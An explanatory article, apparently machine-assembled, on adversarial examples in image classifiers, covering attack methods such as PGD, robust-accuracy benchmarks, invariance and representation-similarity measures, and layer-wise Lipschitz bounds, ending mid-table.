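# Adversarial examples and the small activation changes that alter a neural network's classification

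## Activations, invariance and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most are now neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. The change is often too faint for a person to notice.

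An adversarial image can produce activations close to those of the original image and still receive a different label. Other changes in activations, some of them much larger, leave the label unchanged. It is not obvious what distinguishes the changes that alter the label from those that don't.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described and named adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, about a decade after spammers began fooling simple filters. For a given picture and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that made the network output that label. They found one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. With random noise of size 1, the digits were hardly readable, but the network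 still classified 51% of them correctly. The changes also worked across networks. Scaled up to size 0.1, they produced a 43% error rate on a second network trained on a separate set of digit images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

Current systems still have this weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used slightly altered images to mislead commercial models from several leading AI companies. They needed only basic techniques that researchers have known for over a decade.

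### From pixels to a class

A network computes in layers. The first layer turns the list of pixel values into another list of numbers, and each later layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The list that a layer outputs for one input is that layer's activation. If the list has 512 entries, each picture corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space, so any two pictures have a distance and a direction between them at that layer. Altering a picture moves its point, and the activation shift is the new activation minus the old one.

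The last layer turns an activation into one score per class, called a logit. To compute a class's logit, the network multiplies each entry of the activation by that class's weight for the entry, adds up the products and adds a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. An activation shift is harmful if it changes the predicted class and harmless otherwise.

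Researchers often measure the size of a change by its L2 norm or its L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is the change's straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest single entry, ignoring signs. The two can differ greatly for images. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). If every number changes by 8/255, the L-infinity norm is about 0.03 but the L2 norm is about 1.7, because the many small changes add up.

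Researchers define "slightly changed" with a perturbation budget, epsilon, which is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Image files commonly store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each value may change by at most 8. The budget is an imperfect stand-in for the real requirement, that the true class should not change. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that about 10% of the images attacked within this budget no longer fit their original label, which is why people scored only about 90% on them.

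### How an attacker finds the change

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. To choose the adjustments, an algorithm computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. An attacker can keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient for the pixels instead, and adjust the pixels to raise the loss.

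The standard method of this kind is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a small random change δ to the picture x, inside the budget, and repeats one update:

δ ← project( δ + α · sign( gradient of the loss at x + δ ) )

The gradient has one entry per pixel value. Its sign is +1 where increasing that value would raise the loss and −1 where decreasing it would, so each update moves every value by the same small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The accumulated perturbation may then exceed the budget, so projection clips every entry to between −epsilon and epsilon. The procedure is called "descent" by convention, since raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. With no random start and a single step of size epsilon, it becomes the older fast gradient sign method.

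PGD may not find the worst change within the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks there. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at different peaks, but these were very similar in height. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

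The same work set out adversarial training, the defence that most others build on. For each batch of training pictures, an inner loop runs PGD against the current network, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting pictures. The strength of the inner attack matters because, at the larger budgets, networks trained against the one-step method learned to handle only that method's narrow range of changes and showed no robustness to PGD. Small networks sometimes failed to learn the task and assigned every picture to one class. The procedure is also slow. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one.

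### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack within the budget. An exact measure would count only the pictures for which no permitted change produces a wrong label, but nobody can search every point of a 3,072-dimensional box. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

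For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. To make figures comparable, most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). A picture counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. AutoAttack uses several attacks because one can fail badly against a classifier on which another works well, and because two attacks with the same overall success rate often succeed on different pictures.

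AutoAttack, the strongest standard test, lowers accuracy moderately more than PGD does. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four robust classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, at a budget of 4/255. The best of them, a network called Swin-L, has 79.7% accuracy on unaltered pictures, 63.9% under a hundred steps of PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The gap is larger for the weakest, a ResNet-101, which has 46.5% accuracy under PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is not definitive either, and the maintainers of *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard that uses it, invite outside researchers to submit attacks tailored to a particular defence.

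Without adversarial training, a network's robust accuracy is usually about zero. Salvatore and colleagues report an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0% robust accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for the 8/255 budget and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 75.28%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture, the robust models are on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures.

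### Invariance and robustness

All these figures describe the network's output, not the activations that lead to it. A robust network may be robust because its activations hardly change when the picture changes. Testing this hypothesis requires distinguishing robustness from invariance, as *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (Zaidi, Boix and colleagues, 2020) does. A network is robust to a change if the change does not reduce its accuracy, and invariant to the change if its activations stay the same.

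If a single layer is completely invariant, meaning that it outputs exactly the same numbers for both pictures, the prediction stays the same, because every later layer receives the same input and computes the same result, including the logits. This invariance does not make the prediction correct. A network that gave every picture the same activation would be completely invariant but useless, because it would keep its answer even when the true class changed.

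The converse does not hold, since a network can be robust without identical activations, as Zaidi and colleagues note. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) makes the somewhat stronger claim that robustness requires high, though not complete, invariance, and that high invariance is not sufficient. Whether that is right depends on how one measures invariance, as an example with four numbers shows.

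### A worked example

Suppose a network has two classes, A and B, with equal biases, and the activation feeding the logits is h = (3, 2, 5, 1). Let w = (1, −1, 0, 0) be the weights of A minus the weights of B. The margin of A's logit over B's is then w · h = 3 − 2 = 1, so the network outputs A.

The table shows how different shifts change the margin. It also gives the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, a common measure of how much a representation has changed. This is the cosine of the angle between the two activations, treated as arrows from the origin. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

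| Shift added to h | Length of shift | New activation | Cosine similarity to h | Margin of A over B | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (3, 2, 5, 1) | 1 | 1 | A |
| along (−1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 | 0.8 | (2.43, 2.57, 5, 1) | 0.99 | −0.13 | B |
| along (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | 0.8 | (3.57, 1.43, 5, 1) | 0.99 | 2.13 | A |
| along the third coordinate | 10 | (3, 2, 15, 1) | 0.92 | 1 | A |

A shift of length 0.8 flips the class, although the activation stays almost the same by cosine similarity. The opposite shift, with the same length and nearly the same similarity, more than doubles the margin. A shift of length 10 leaves the margin unchanged because the third coordinate has the same weight for both classes. Ranking these shifts by size or similarity would therefore identify the wrong one as dangerous. The last row is also evidence against the claim that high invariance is necessary,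 at least if invariance is measured by distance, because the activation moves by more than its original length (about 6.2) without changing the decision.

How short can a harmful shift be? The logits are weighted sums, so a shift δ changes the margin by exactly w · δ. That product equals the length of w, times the length of δ, times the cosine of the angle between them. For a shift of given length, the margin falls fastest when the cosine is −1, that is, when δ points directly against w. It then falls by the length of w for every unit of shift, and reaches zero at

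shortest flipping distance = margin / length of w

Here the length of w is √2, so the distance is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The harmful shift in the table has the ideal direction and goes slightly past that point, because 1 − 0.8 × √2 is about −0.13.

The same argument works for the L-infinity norm. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the margin can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of w, which is 2 in this case, and the shortest distance is 0.5. PGD would find this direction by itself. Start it at h, with steps of 0.2 and a budget of 0.6. The first two coordinates go to (2.8, 2.2), then (2.6, 2.4), then (2.4, 2.6), and the margin goes from 1 to 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The other coordinates have a gradient of zero and stay put. A fourth step would overrun the budget, and projection would undo it. (A real attacker can choose only the pixels, and has to produce the activation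 shift through them.)

With more than two classes, one must check the boundary with every other class. Suppose there is a third class C, and the weights of A minus those of C are (2, 2, −2, 2). A's logit exceeds C's by 2, so B is still the runner-up. But this weight difference has length 4, so the boundary with C is at a distance of 0.5, nearer than the boundary with B. The shift of 10 in the third coordinate, which did not change the classification when A and B were the only classes, puts C ahead of A by 18. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general rule for a linear classifier, which is to divide each other class's logit gap by the length of its weight difference and take the smallest result as the distance to the nearest boundary.

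### From the last layer to the whole network

The formula is exact only when the logits are weighted sums of the quantity being shifted. A deep network's logits are not weighted sums of its input pixels, and the boundary between two classes is curved. The DeepFool method therefore approximates the network as linear around the current picture, using the difference between the gradients of two logits in place of w. It moves the picture to the estimated boundary and repeats the process until the label changes.

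The change that DeepFool finds may not be the shortest one. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) states that the shortest change must meet the boundary at a right angle, and that any scaled-down version of it must leave the class unchanged. DeepFool's changes often don't meet the boundary at a right angle. The shift of 0.8 in the two-class example does, but it isn't the shortest change because nine tenths of it (0.72) still flips the class.

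*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) applies the same approximation to activations at any layer. It estimates the distance as the logit gap divided by the size of the difference between the two logits' gradients with respect to that layer's activation. The paper also calls this distance a margin, but it is different from the logit gap, and a network with steep gradients can have a large gap and a short distance. In the middle of a network there is no fixed w, because the gradients depend on the picture, so the direction in which a shift reduces the logit gap fastest also depends on the picture.

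A distance at one layer also does not translate simply into a distance at another. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) notes that the layers distort distances between the input and the activations, so methods that push activations away from a boundary do not necessarily push the images away from it. A flipping distance of 0.71 in the last layer may correspond to a large change in the pixels or an invisible one.

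Real networks are at best partially invariant, so a small change to an image still shifts their activations somewhat. If the shift is smaller than the distance to the nearest class boundary, the predicted class stays the same whatever the shift's direction. A larger shift may change the class, depending on how much of it is in a direction that reduces the margin, which cannot be determined from the shift's size alone. Zaidi and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own attempt to measure invariance. They write that it is hard to determine whether small changes in a network's activity reduce its robustness, and they give adversarial perturbations as an example.

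## Networks trained on blurred, noisy and rotated images: what partial invariance shows

Training a network on blurred pictures usually makes it robust to blur. The network may have become invariant, with similar activations for a picture and its blurred copy, or it may have learned what each kind of object looks like when blurred, with quite different activations for the two. Zaidi and colleagues found a way to tell these explanations apart without first deciding how much change in the activations is too much. Only the first explanation predicts that the robustness will extend to kinds of objects the network has never seen blurred.

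### Blurring some categories and testing the others

Suppose a network learns to recognise 388 people. During training it sees some of them (the exposed categories) both sharp and blurred, and the rest only sharp. If blurring leaves the activations unchanged, the network will give a blurred picture the same label as the sharp original, whoever is in it. If the network has instead learned what particular people look like when blurred, it will fail on blurred pictures of everyone else. Poor accuracy on blurred pictures of unexposed categories is evidence against invariance. Good accuracy is weaker evidence for invariance, because the network might achieve it in some other way.

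Each network in the experiment learned one transformation. Training pictures from the exposed categories appeared transformed half of the time, and the network always had to choose among all the categories, so accuracy figures stay comparable as the number of exposed categories grows. The twelve transformations belonged to four families:

- colour: greyscale, and a 180-degree rotation of the hues
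- convolutional filters: blur, a high-pass filter (which keeps edges and fine detail), horizontal and vertical edge filters, and inverted contrast
- noise: white noise, and "salt and pepper" noise, which turns half of the pixels black or white
- geometric: rotation by 90 or 180 degrees, and thinning, which halves the width of the picture

The blur, noise and rotation are much larger changes than adversarial ones. For instance, the researchers increased the blur until a network trained on unaltered faces classified fewer than 10% of the blurred faces correctly.

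They tested all twelve transformations on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, using FaceScrub, a collection of over 50,000 photographs of 388 people. For ImageNet, they used ResNet-18, a more modern network, and only four transformations (blur, high-pass filtering and the two kinds of noise). ImageNet's photographs already show objects in many orientations, sizes and colours, so they could not keep some of the other transformations out of training.

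When very few categories were exposed, meaning shown transformed during training, the networks classified transformed pictures of those categories with nearly 100% accuracy but did badly on transformed pictures of the others. They had learned to use the transformation as a clue to the category. If only a few people appear blurred in training, a blurred face probably belongs to one of them, and the networks did mostly mistake blurred pictures of unexposed people for exposed ones. They were therefore robust to the blur on exposed classes without being invariant to it. Presumably the blur shifted the activations towards the exposed classes, which is harmful only for pictures from other classes.

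As the researchers exposed more categories, accuracy on the unexposed ones rose at a rate that depended on the transformation. For colour changes, a few exposed categories were enough, probably because ordinary photographs already vary in lighting. For filters and noise, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of exposed people in FaceScrub, but much more slowly in ImageNet, perhaps because faces resemble one another more than ImageNet's thousand kinds of object do. For rotation, accuracy on unexposed categories improved by only a few percentage points. The researchers suggest that rotation is harder because it rearranges the parts of an object over long distances, whereas blur only affects neighbouring pixels.

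### Scoring invariance neuron by neuron

The team also measured the activations directly, treating each entry of a layer's activation as a neuron. Most neurons output little or nothing for any given picture, and still do when the picture is blurred. Counting them would make almost any network look invariant, so the researchers counted only active neurons.

To decide which neurons are active, they first rescaled each neuron's output so that its maximum over all the pictures was 1. A neuron counts as active for a picture if its output exceeds a threshold for either the original or the transformed version. They chose the highest threshold at which ablating all the inactive neurons (setting their outputs to zero) lowered accuracy by about 1%. This was 0.1 for FaceScrub and 0.05 for ImageNet. Only 10 to 20% of the neurons were active for a typical picture. Ablating those instead lowered accuracy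 to only a little above chance, so the inactive neurons do contribute something, though most of it is redundant.

If an active neuron has output a for the original and a′ for the transformed picture, its invariance score is

1 − |a′ − a| / (a′ + a)

If a neuron's output falls from 1.0 to 0.9, its score is 1 − 0.1/1.9, or about 0.95. If the output halves, the score is 0.67, and if it drops to zero, the score is 0. The researchers averaged each neuron's score over the pictures for which it was active.

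In the second-to-last layer, invariance scores rose with the number of exposed categories. They rose about twice as much for local changes, such as blur and high-pass filtering, as for geometric ones. Unless very few categories were exposed, the scores were nearly the same for exposed and unexposed categories, so the invariance extended beyond the objects on which the network had learned it. Networks with higher scores were also more accurate on unexposed categories, but high accuracy on exposed categories occurred with and without invariance. An Inception network, which differs in design from AlexNet, showed the same pattern on FaceScrub and had more invariant neurons than AlexNet.

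It is less clear what the networks do when they lack invariance. Zaidi and colleagues found that some neurons respond mainly to rotated pictures, some mainly to upright ones, and many fall in between. Specialised neurons therefore seem to be part of the explanation, but the researchers do not settle on a mechanism.

### What a score of 0.97 leaves open

High invariance in these experiments is associated with robustness to blur or noise in general, but it doesn't guarantee robustness on any particular image. Zaidi and colleagues acknowledge this, citing adversarial perturbations as an example. They add that a high but imperfect invariance score may even be a by-product unrelated to why the network is robust.

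A made-up layer of 100 active neurons, each with an output of 0.5, illustrates the arithmetic. In the margin between the top two classes, 52 of the neurons have a weight of +1 and 48 have a weight of −1, so the margin is 26 − 24 = 2. Changing every output by 0.025 gives each neuron an invariance score of about 0.97 or 0.98. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel out, the margin typically moves by about 0.25, and the class stays the same. If instead the neurons with positive weights all fall and those with negative weights all rise, the margin drops by 2.5 to −0.5 and the class changes.

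The scores in the two cases are practically identical because the formula ignores the sign of each change and the weights that the next layer gives to it. There is no reason to expect the changes caused by blur to line up with those weights, but an attacker who follows the gradient is looking for changes that do. A score of 0.97 can therefore be reassuring about how a network handles blur while being almost no evidence of how it handles adversarial examples.

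### Comparing whole layers

Most researchers who compare activations use a single score for a whole layer. The most popular is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. It takes two sets of activations for the same n pictures. They can come from two networks, from two layers, or from one layer before and after an attack. The usual, linear version works as follows:

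1. In each set, subtract every neuron's average over the pictures.
2. For every pair of pictures i and j, take the dot product of their activations. This gives an n-by-n table for each set, K and L, which records which pictures the layer treats as alike.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two tables, as if each were one long list of numbers.

In symbols, with the sums running over all pairs of pictures,

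CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij² )

CKA scores range from 0 to 1. Rotating or reflecting all the points together doesn't change their dot products, so it doesn't change the CKA score either. This is useful for comparing two networks, because their neurons come in no common order. Older scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are also unchanged by stretching and every other invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues showed that no score with this property is meaningful when a layer has more neurons than there are pictures. They also showed that CKA, unlike CCA, reliably matches corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting weights.

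Whether CKA responds to the changes that matter is a separate question, which *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) frames in terms of sensitivity and specificity. A good score should react to changes in the activations that affect a network's behaviour (sensitivity) and not to those that don't (specificity). This is nearly the distinction between harmful and harmless shifts, applied to a collection of inputs.

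The researchers tested sensitivity by deleting principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model. Principal components are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The researchers removed more and more of them, starting with the smallest. They measured how much useful information was left by training a simple linear classifier (a probe) to tell from the remaining activations whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The probe's accuracy began at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. They considered a change detectable once the damaged activations scored as further from the originals than two copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights scored from each other.

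| Score | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Orthogonal Procrustes, a much older measure, rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and then measures the remaining distance. Projection-weighted CCA has the best sensitivity in the table but fails on specificity. By this measure, the seventh layers of two copies of BERT were further apart than the seventh layer of one copy was from any other layer in the same copy.

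CKA misses so much because the directions with the largest variance dominate it. Suppose activations vary along only two independent directions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the class depends only on the second. Deleting the second direction destroys all the information about the class. But CKA weights each direction by the fourth power of its standard deviation, which is 10,000 for the first and 1 for the second, so CKA between the old and new activations is 0.99995.

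The same team also trained 100 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, and measured their accuracy on pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and altered contrast. Accuracy varied noticeably between classifiers. The similarity of their activations on clean pictures hardly predicted these differences. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match in ordering, was 0.06 when similarity was measured with Procrustes and 0.04 with CKA.

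CKA can also fall sharply after an unimportant change to the activations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that started with two identical sets of activations. Moving the activation of a single input in one set reduced CKA to almost zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a later, larger benchmark with 24 similarity measures and six tests. Two of the tests compare similarity with differences in the networks' predictions, but none uses adversarial inputs.

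### Clean and adversarial activations, layer by layer

In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used CKA to compare a network's activations on clean images with those on the same images after twenty steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, they used a Wide ResNet and the usual budget of 8/255.

In the ordinary network, an adversarial image and its original produced nearly identical activations in the early layers. In networks trained on two subsets of ImageNet, this was true of up to a third of the layers. Similarity then declined to close to zero at the final layer, as one would expect of an attack that reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

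In the adversarially trained network, by contrast, clean and adversarial activations remained very similar until about the last ten of roughly 80 layers (every small operation counted as a layer). Yet the network's accuracy fell from 87.6% on clean test pictures to 44.2% under attack. The attack therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one for about 43% of the test pictures, while the similarity score stayed high through most of the network. On its training pictures, the network reached 98.2% accuracy under attack.

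An average over thousands of pictures might hide a few that moved a long way. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, avoided this by checking pictures one at a time, in two CIFAR-10 networks without adversarial training. They used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points on a flat map, keeping neighbours together where possible. They counted a clean picture and its attacked copy as overlapping if the two were closer on the map than the clean picture was to the nearest clean picture of another class. This is a better measure than similarity alone because it compares the shift with the distance to another class. Nearly all pairs overlapped in the first layers and almost none in the last ones, where the attacked pictures had moved into clusters with pictures of other classes.

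The overlap did not always decline steadily. In one network, under the L-infinity attack, it dropped sharply at an early layer, recovered almost completely, and then fell to zero. This may be a real effect or an artifact of t-SNE, which distorts distances. Either way, these results agree with the CKA results on where the damage becomes visible in an ordinary network.

*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) concludes that a network becomes robust by keeping its clean and adversarial activations similar, especially in layers near the end. The paper repeats the comparison with contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to give similar activations to two versions of the same picture and different activations to different pictures. Adversarial training again made clean and adversarial activations much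 more similar, and larger training budgets increased the similarity further, mostly in the late layers. After adversarial training without labels, similarity dipped in the middle of the network. Further adversarial training with labels reduced the dip and made the network more robust.

These findings establish only a correlation. Changing the training budget or adding labels alters the weights in many ways, including in the last layer, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of similarity. We would also expect the link to be closest in the late layers, since a small shift there has few steps left in which to grow.

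*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) provides direct evidence that the last layer matters. It compares different ImageNet networks on ordinary pictures. Among networks trained with larger adversarial budgets, activations in the layer before the last were more similar by CKA and three other measures, but predictions agreed less often. Three of the four measures also gave higher similarity for pictures on which two networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed. The fourth, based on each picture's ten nearest neighbours, was lower for the disagreements, but by less than one neighbour.

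The researchers then replaced the last layers of the most robust networks with newly trained ones. Most pairs of networks then agreed more often than before, although the new layers were less accurate. This suggests that the disagreement came from the original last layers, which applied different weights to similar activations. Klabunde and colleagues recommend using similarity scores for exploration and checking any conclusion by another method.

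### A proof that similarity is enough

A theorem in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* appears to contradict all this. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. They call two sets of activations representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input, and functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer. The theorem follows because the input determines the correct answer, so activations that contain the same information about the input must also contain the same information about the answer.

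It does not follow that a network with similar clean and adversarial activations is robust. In a footnote to the definitions, Almudévar and Ortega explain that "similarity" means perfect equivalence. For activations that are only nearly equivalent, they rely on experiments with 58 networks and 12,459 pairs of layers, trained on standard image collections from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and without attacks. The experiments use a stitcher, which is a small extra layer trained to translate one network's activations into a form that another network's later layers can use. The functional score is the accuracy with the stitcher divided by the accuracy without it. The representational score is

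1 − (mean squared error of the best translation) / (variance of the activations)

Each score is the worse of the results for the two directions of translation. As the representational score approached 1, the probability that the functional score exceeded 0.95 also approached 1.

This is good evidence about average behaviour on ordinary pictures. CKA closely tracked the representational score for simple fully connected networks. However, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA can differ a good deal from what stitching measures on pictures built to give one network the same activations as the originals. Average behaviour on ordinary pictures differs from robustness in three ways.

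Suppose the network in the earlier example, whose activations have spread 10 and 1 along two directions, predicts the class from the sign of the second coordinate, and an attacker reverses that coordinate for every picture. The attacked activations contain the same information as the clean ones, so the two sets are equivalent under the theorem. CKA between them is exactly 1 because the attack is a reflection. A stitcher could restore full accuracy by reversing the coordinate again, but a network under attack has no stitcher. It still uses the last layer it was trained with, so it now misclassifies every picture it used to classify correctly.

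Both scores are averages over pictures, so they can also stay high when the network fails on a small share of them. Suppose an attack replaces the activations of 1% of the pictures with those of unrelated pictures and leaves the rest unchanged. The squared distance between the activations of two unrelated pictures is on average twice the variance, so the mean squared error is about 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 times the variance even without any translation. The representational score is therefore at least about 0.98. Accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, even if the network misclassifies every picture in that 1%, so the functional score also stays above 0.95 for any reasonably accurate network.

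The last difference is that tests with blur or random noise measure the effect of a typical change, while an attacker searches for a harmful one. Harmful directions may be so rare that such a test never includes one. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on digits, deliberately chosen changes caused far more errors than much larger random noise. To guarantee a picture's label from its activations, one must show that the largest activation shift a change within the budget can cause is shorter than the distance to the nearest class boundary. An average over pictures or random changes cannot establish this. The largest shift depends on how much the network's layers can amplify a change.

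## How a small change in the image grows from layer to layer

A neuron in the first layer multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an attacker may change each of n pixel values by at most ε. The neuron's sum rises most if the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. As with the margin in the earlier worked example, the rise is then

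ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring signs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built their explanation of adversarial examples on this formula. No pixel value changes by more than ε, however many there are, but the effect on the neuron grows in proportion to n.

Changes with random signs mostly cancel out, as they did in the example with 100 neurons. They typically move the sum by ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is ε · m · √n if all n weights have size m. For a CIFAR-10 picture (3,072 values), with the usual budget of 8/255 and weights of size 0.01, the matched change moves the sum by 0.96 and a random one by about 0.017. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values), the figures are 47 and 0.12. A neuron with more inputs may well have smaller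 weights, which would lower both figures for the photograph, but their ratio would still be √n, or about 388, compared with 55 for the CIFAR-10 picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on handwritten digits. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when the fast gradient sign method changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a linear classifier, this method finds the worst possible change of that size. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training on random changes of the same size per pixel lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while adversarial training lowered it to 17.9%.

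A deep network is not linear, however. Most networks follow each weighted sum with a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within small regions of the space of images, and its slope changes at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its attacked copy lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but the finding rules out only the strict version, in which the network is linear all the way from the picture to its attacked copy. A one-step attack can still succeed if the slope changes many times but keeps roughly the same direction, so the arithmetic is still a reasonable explanation of why many tiny changes can together have a large effect.

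### How far the layers can stretch a change

In a convolutional network, a first-layer neuron receives only a small patch of the picture. In AlexNet the patch is 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 values, so a matched change has about 19 times the effect of a random one. The attacker also can't match every neuron's weights at once, because all the neurons share the same picture. A limit on how far the whole activation can move therefore has to be calculated for the layer as a unit, which Szegedy and colleagues had done a year earlier.

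A typical layer computes max(0, W h + b), where h is the activation from the layer before, W is the table of weights and b is a list of constants. For two inputs that differ by δ, the constants cancel, and the weighted sums differ by W δ. The ReLU can't move two numbers further apart. The length of the shift after the layer is therefore at most s times its length before, where s is the largest factor by which W lengthens any arrow (its largest singular value, or spectral norm). Applying this to each of K layers in turn gives

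length of final shift ≤ s₁ · s₂ · … · s_K · length of the change in the image

For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed factors of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the remaining three layers. The product of these factors is about 790,000, not counting the network's normalisation steps.

Real changes grow far less than that limit, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer stretches a change by at most a factor of 3, so the limit is 9, but together they multiply both coordinates by only 1.5.

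*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) estimates the size of this effect in an idealised network, in which each layer stretches one direction much more than the others and these directions are random. Each ReLU step in such a network reduces the limit by a factor of about π, which comes to a factor of roughly 100 for five layers of weights. The reduction may be smaller in real networks, because their layers aren't independent of one another. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) points out that ReLU and pooling steps also tend to shrink distances. Its limits were about 2,500 for a version of AlexNet and almost 10 trillion for the deeper GoogLeNet.

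*Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) notes that the limit also has to hold for every possible input, while the network only receives a small subset of them. Limits that apply only near a given picture can be much lower. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) computed such limits for three networks, including AlexNet, and found that they were well below the general limit for small changes and approached it as the changes grew. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the simple product as arguably the most popular limit for large networks, because it is easy to compute.

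A small enough product of the layers' factors rules out adversarial examples, and some robustness guarantees rely on this, but a large product doesn't prove that they exist. Similarly, a layer whose factor exceeds 1 may still shrink the particular change that reaches it, although *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes every such layer as amplifying the change. Measurements of growth usually compare the change's length with the activation's, rather than use the change's length alone, because a layer that doubles every number doubles both, which by itself brings the network no closer to a different decision.

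### The noise that a denoiser leaves behind

Liao, Liang and colleagues reported such measurements at the end of 2017 in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. To protect Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, they used denoisers, which are networks that clean each picture before the classifier receives it. They trained the denoisers to take an attacked picture and output one whose pixels were as close as possible to the original's. The table shows the results for attacks with a budget of 16/255 on the classifier.

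| Picture given to the classifier | Pixel distance from the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, not cleaned | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
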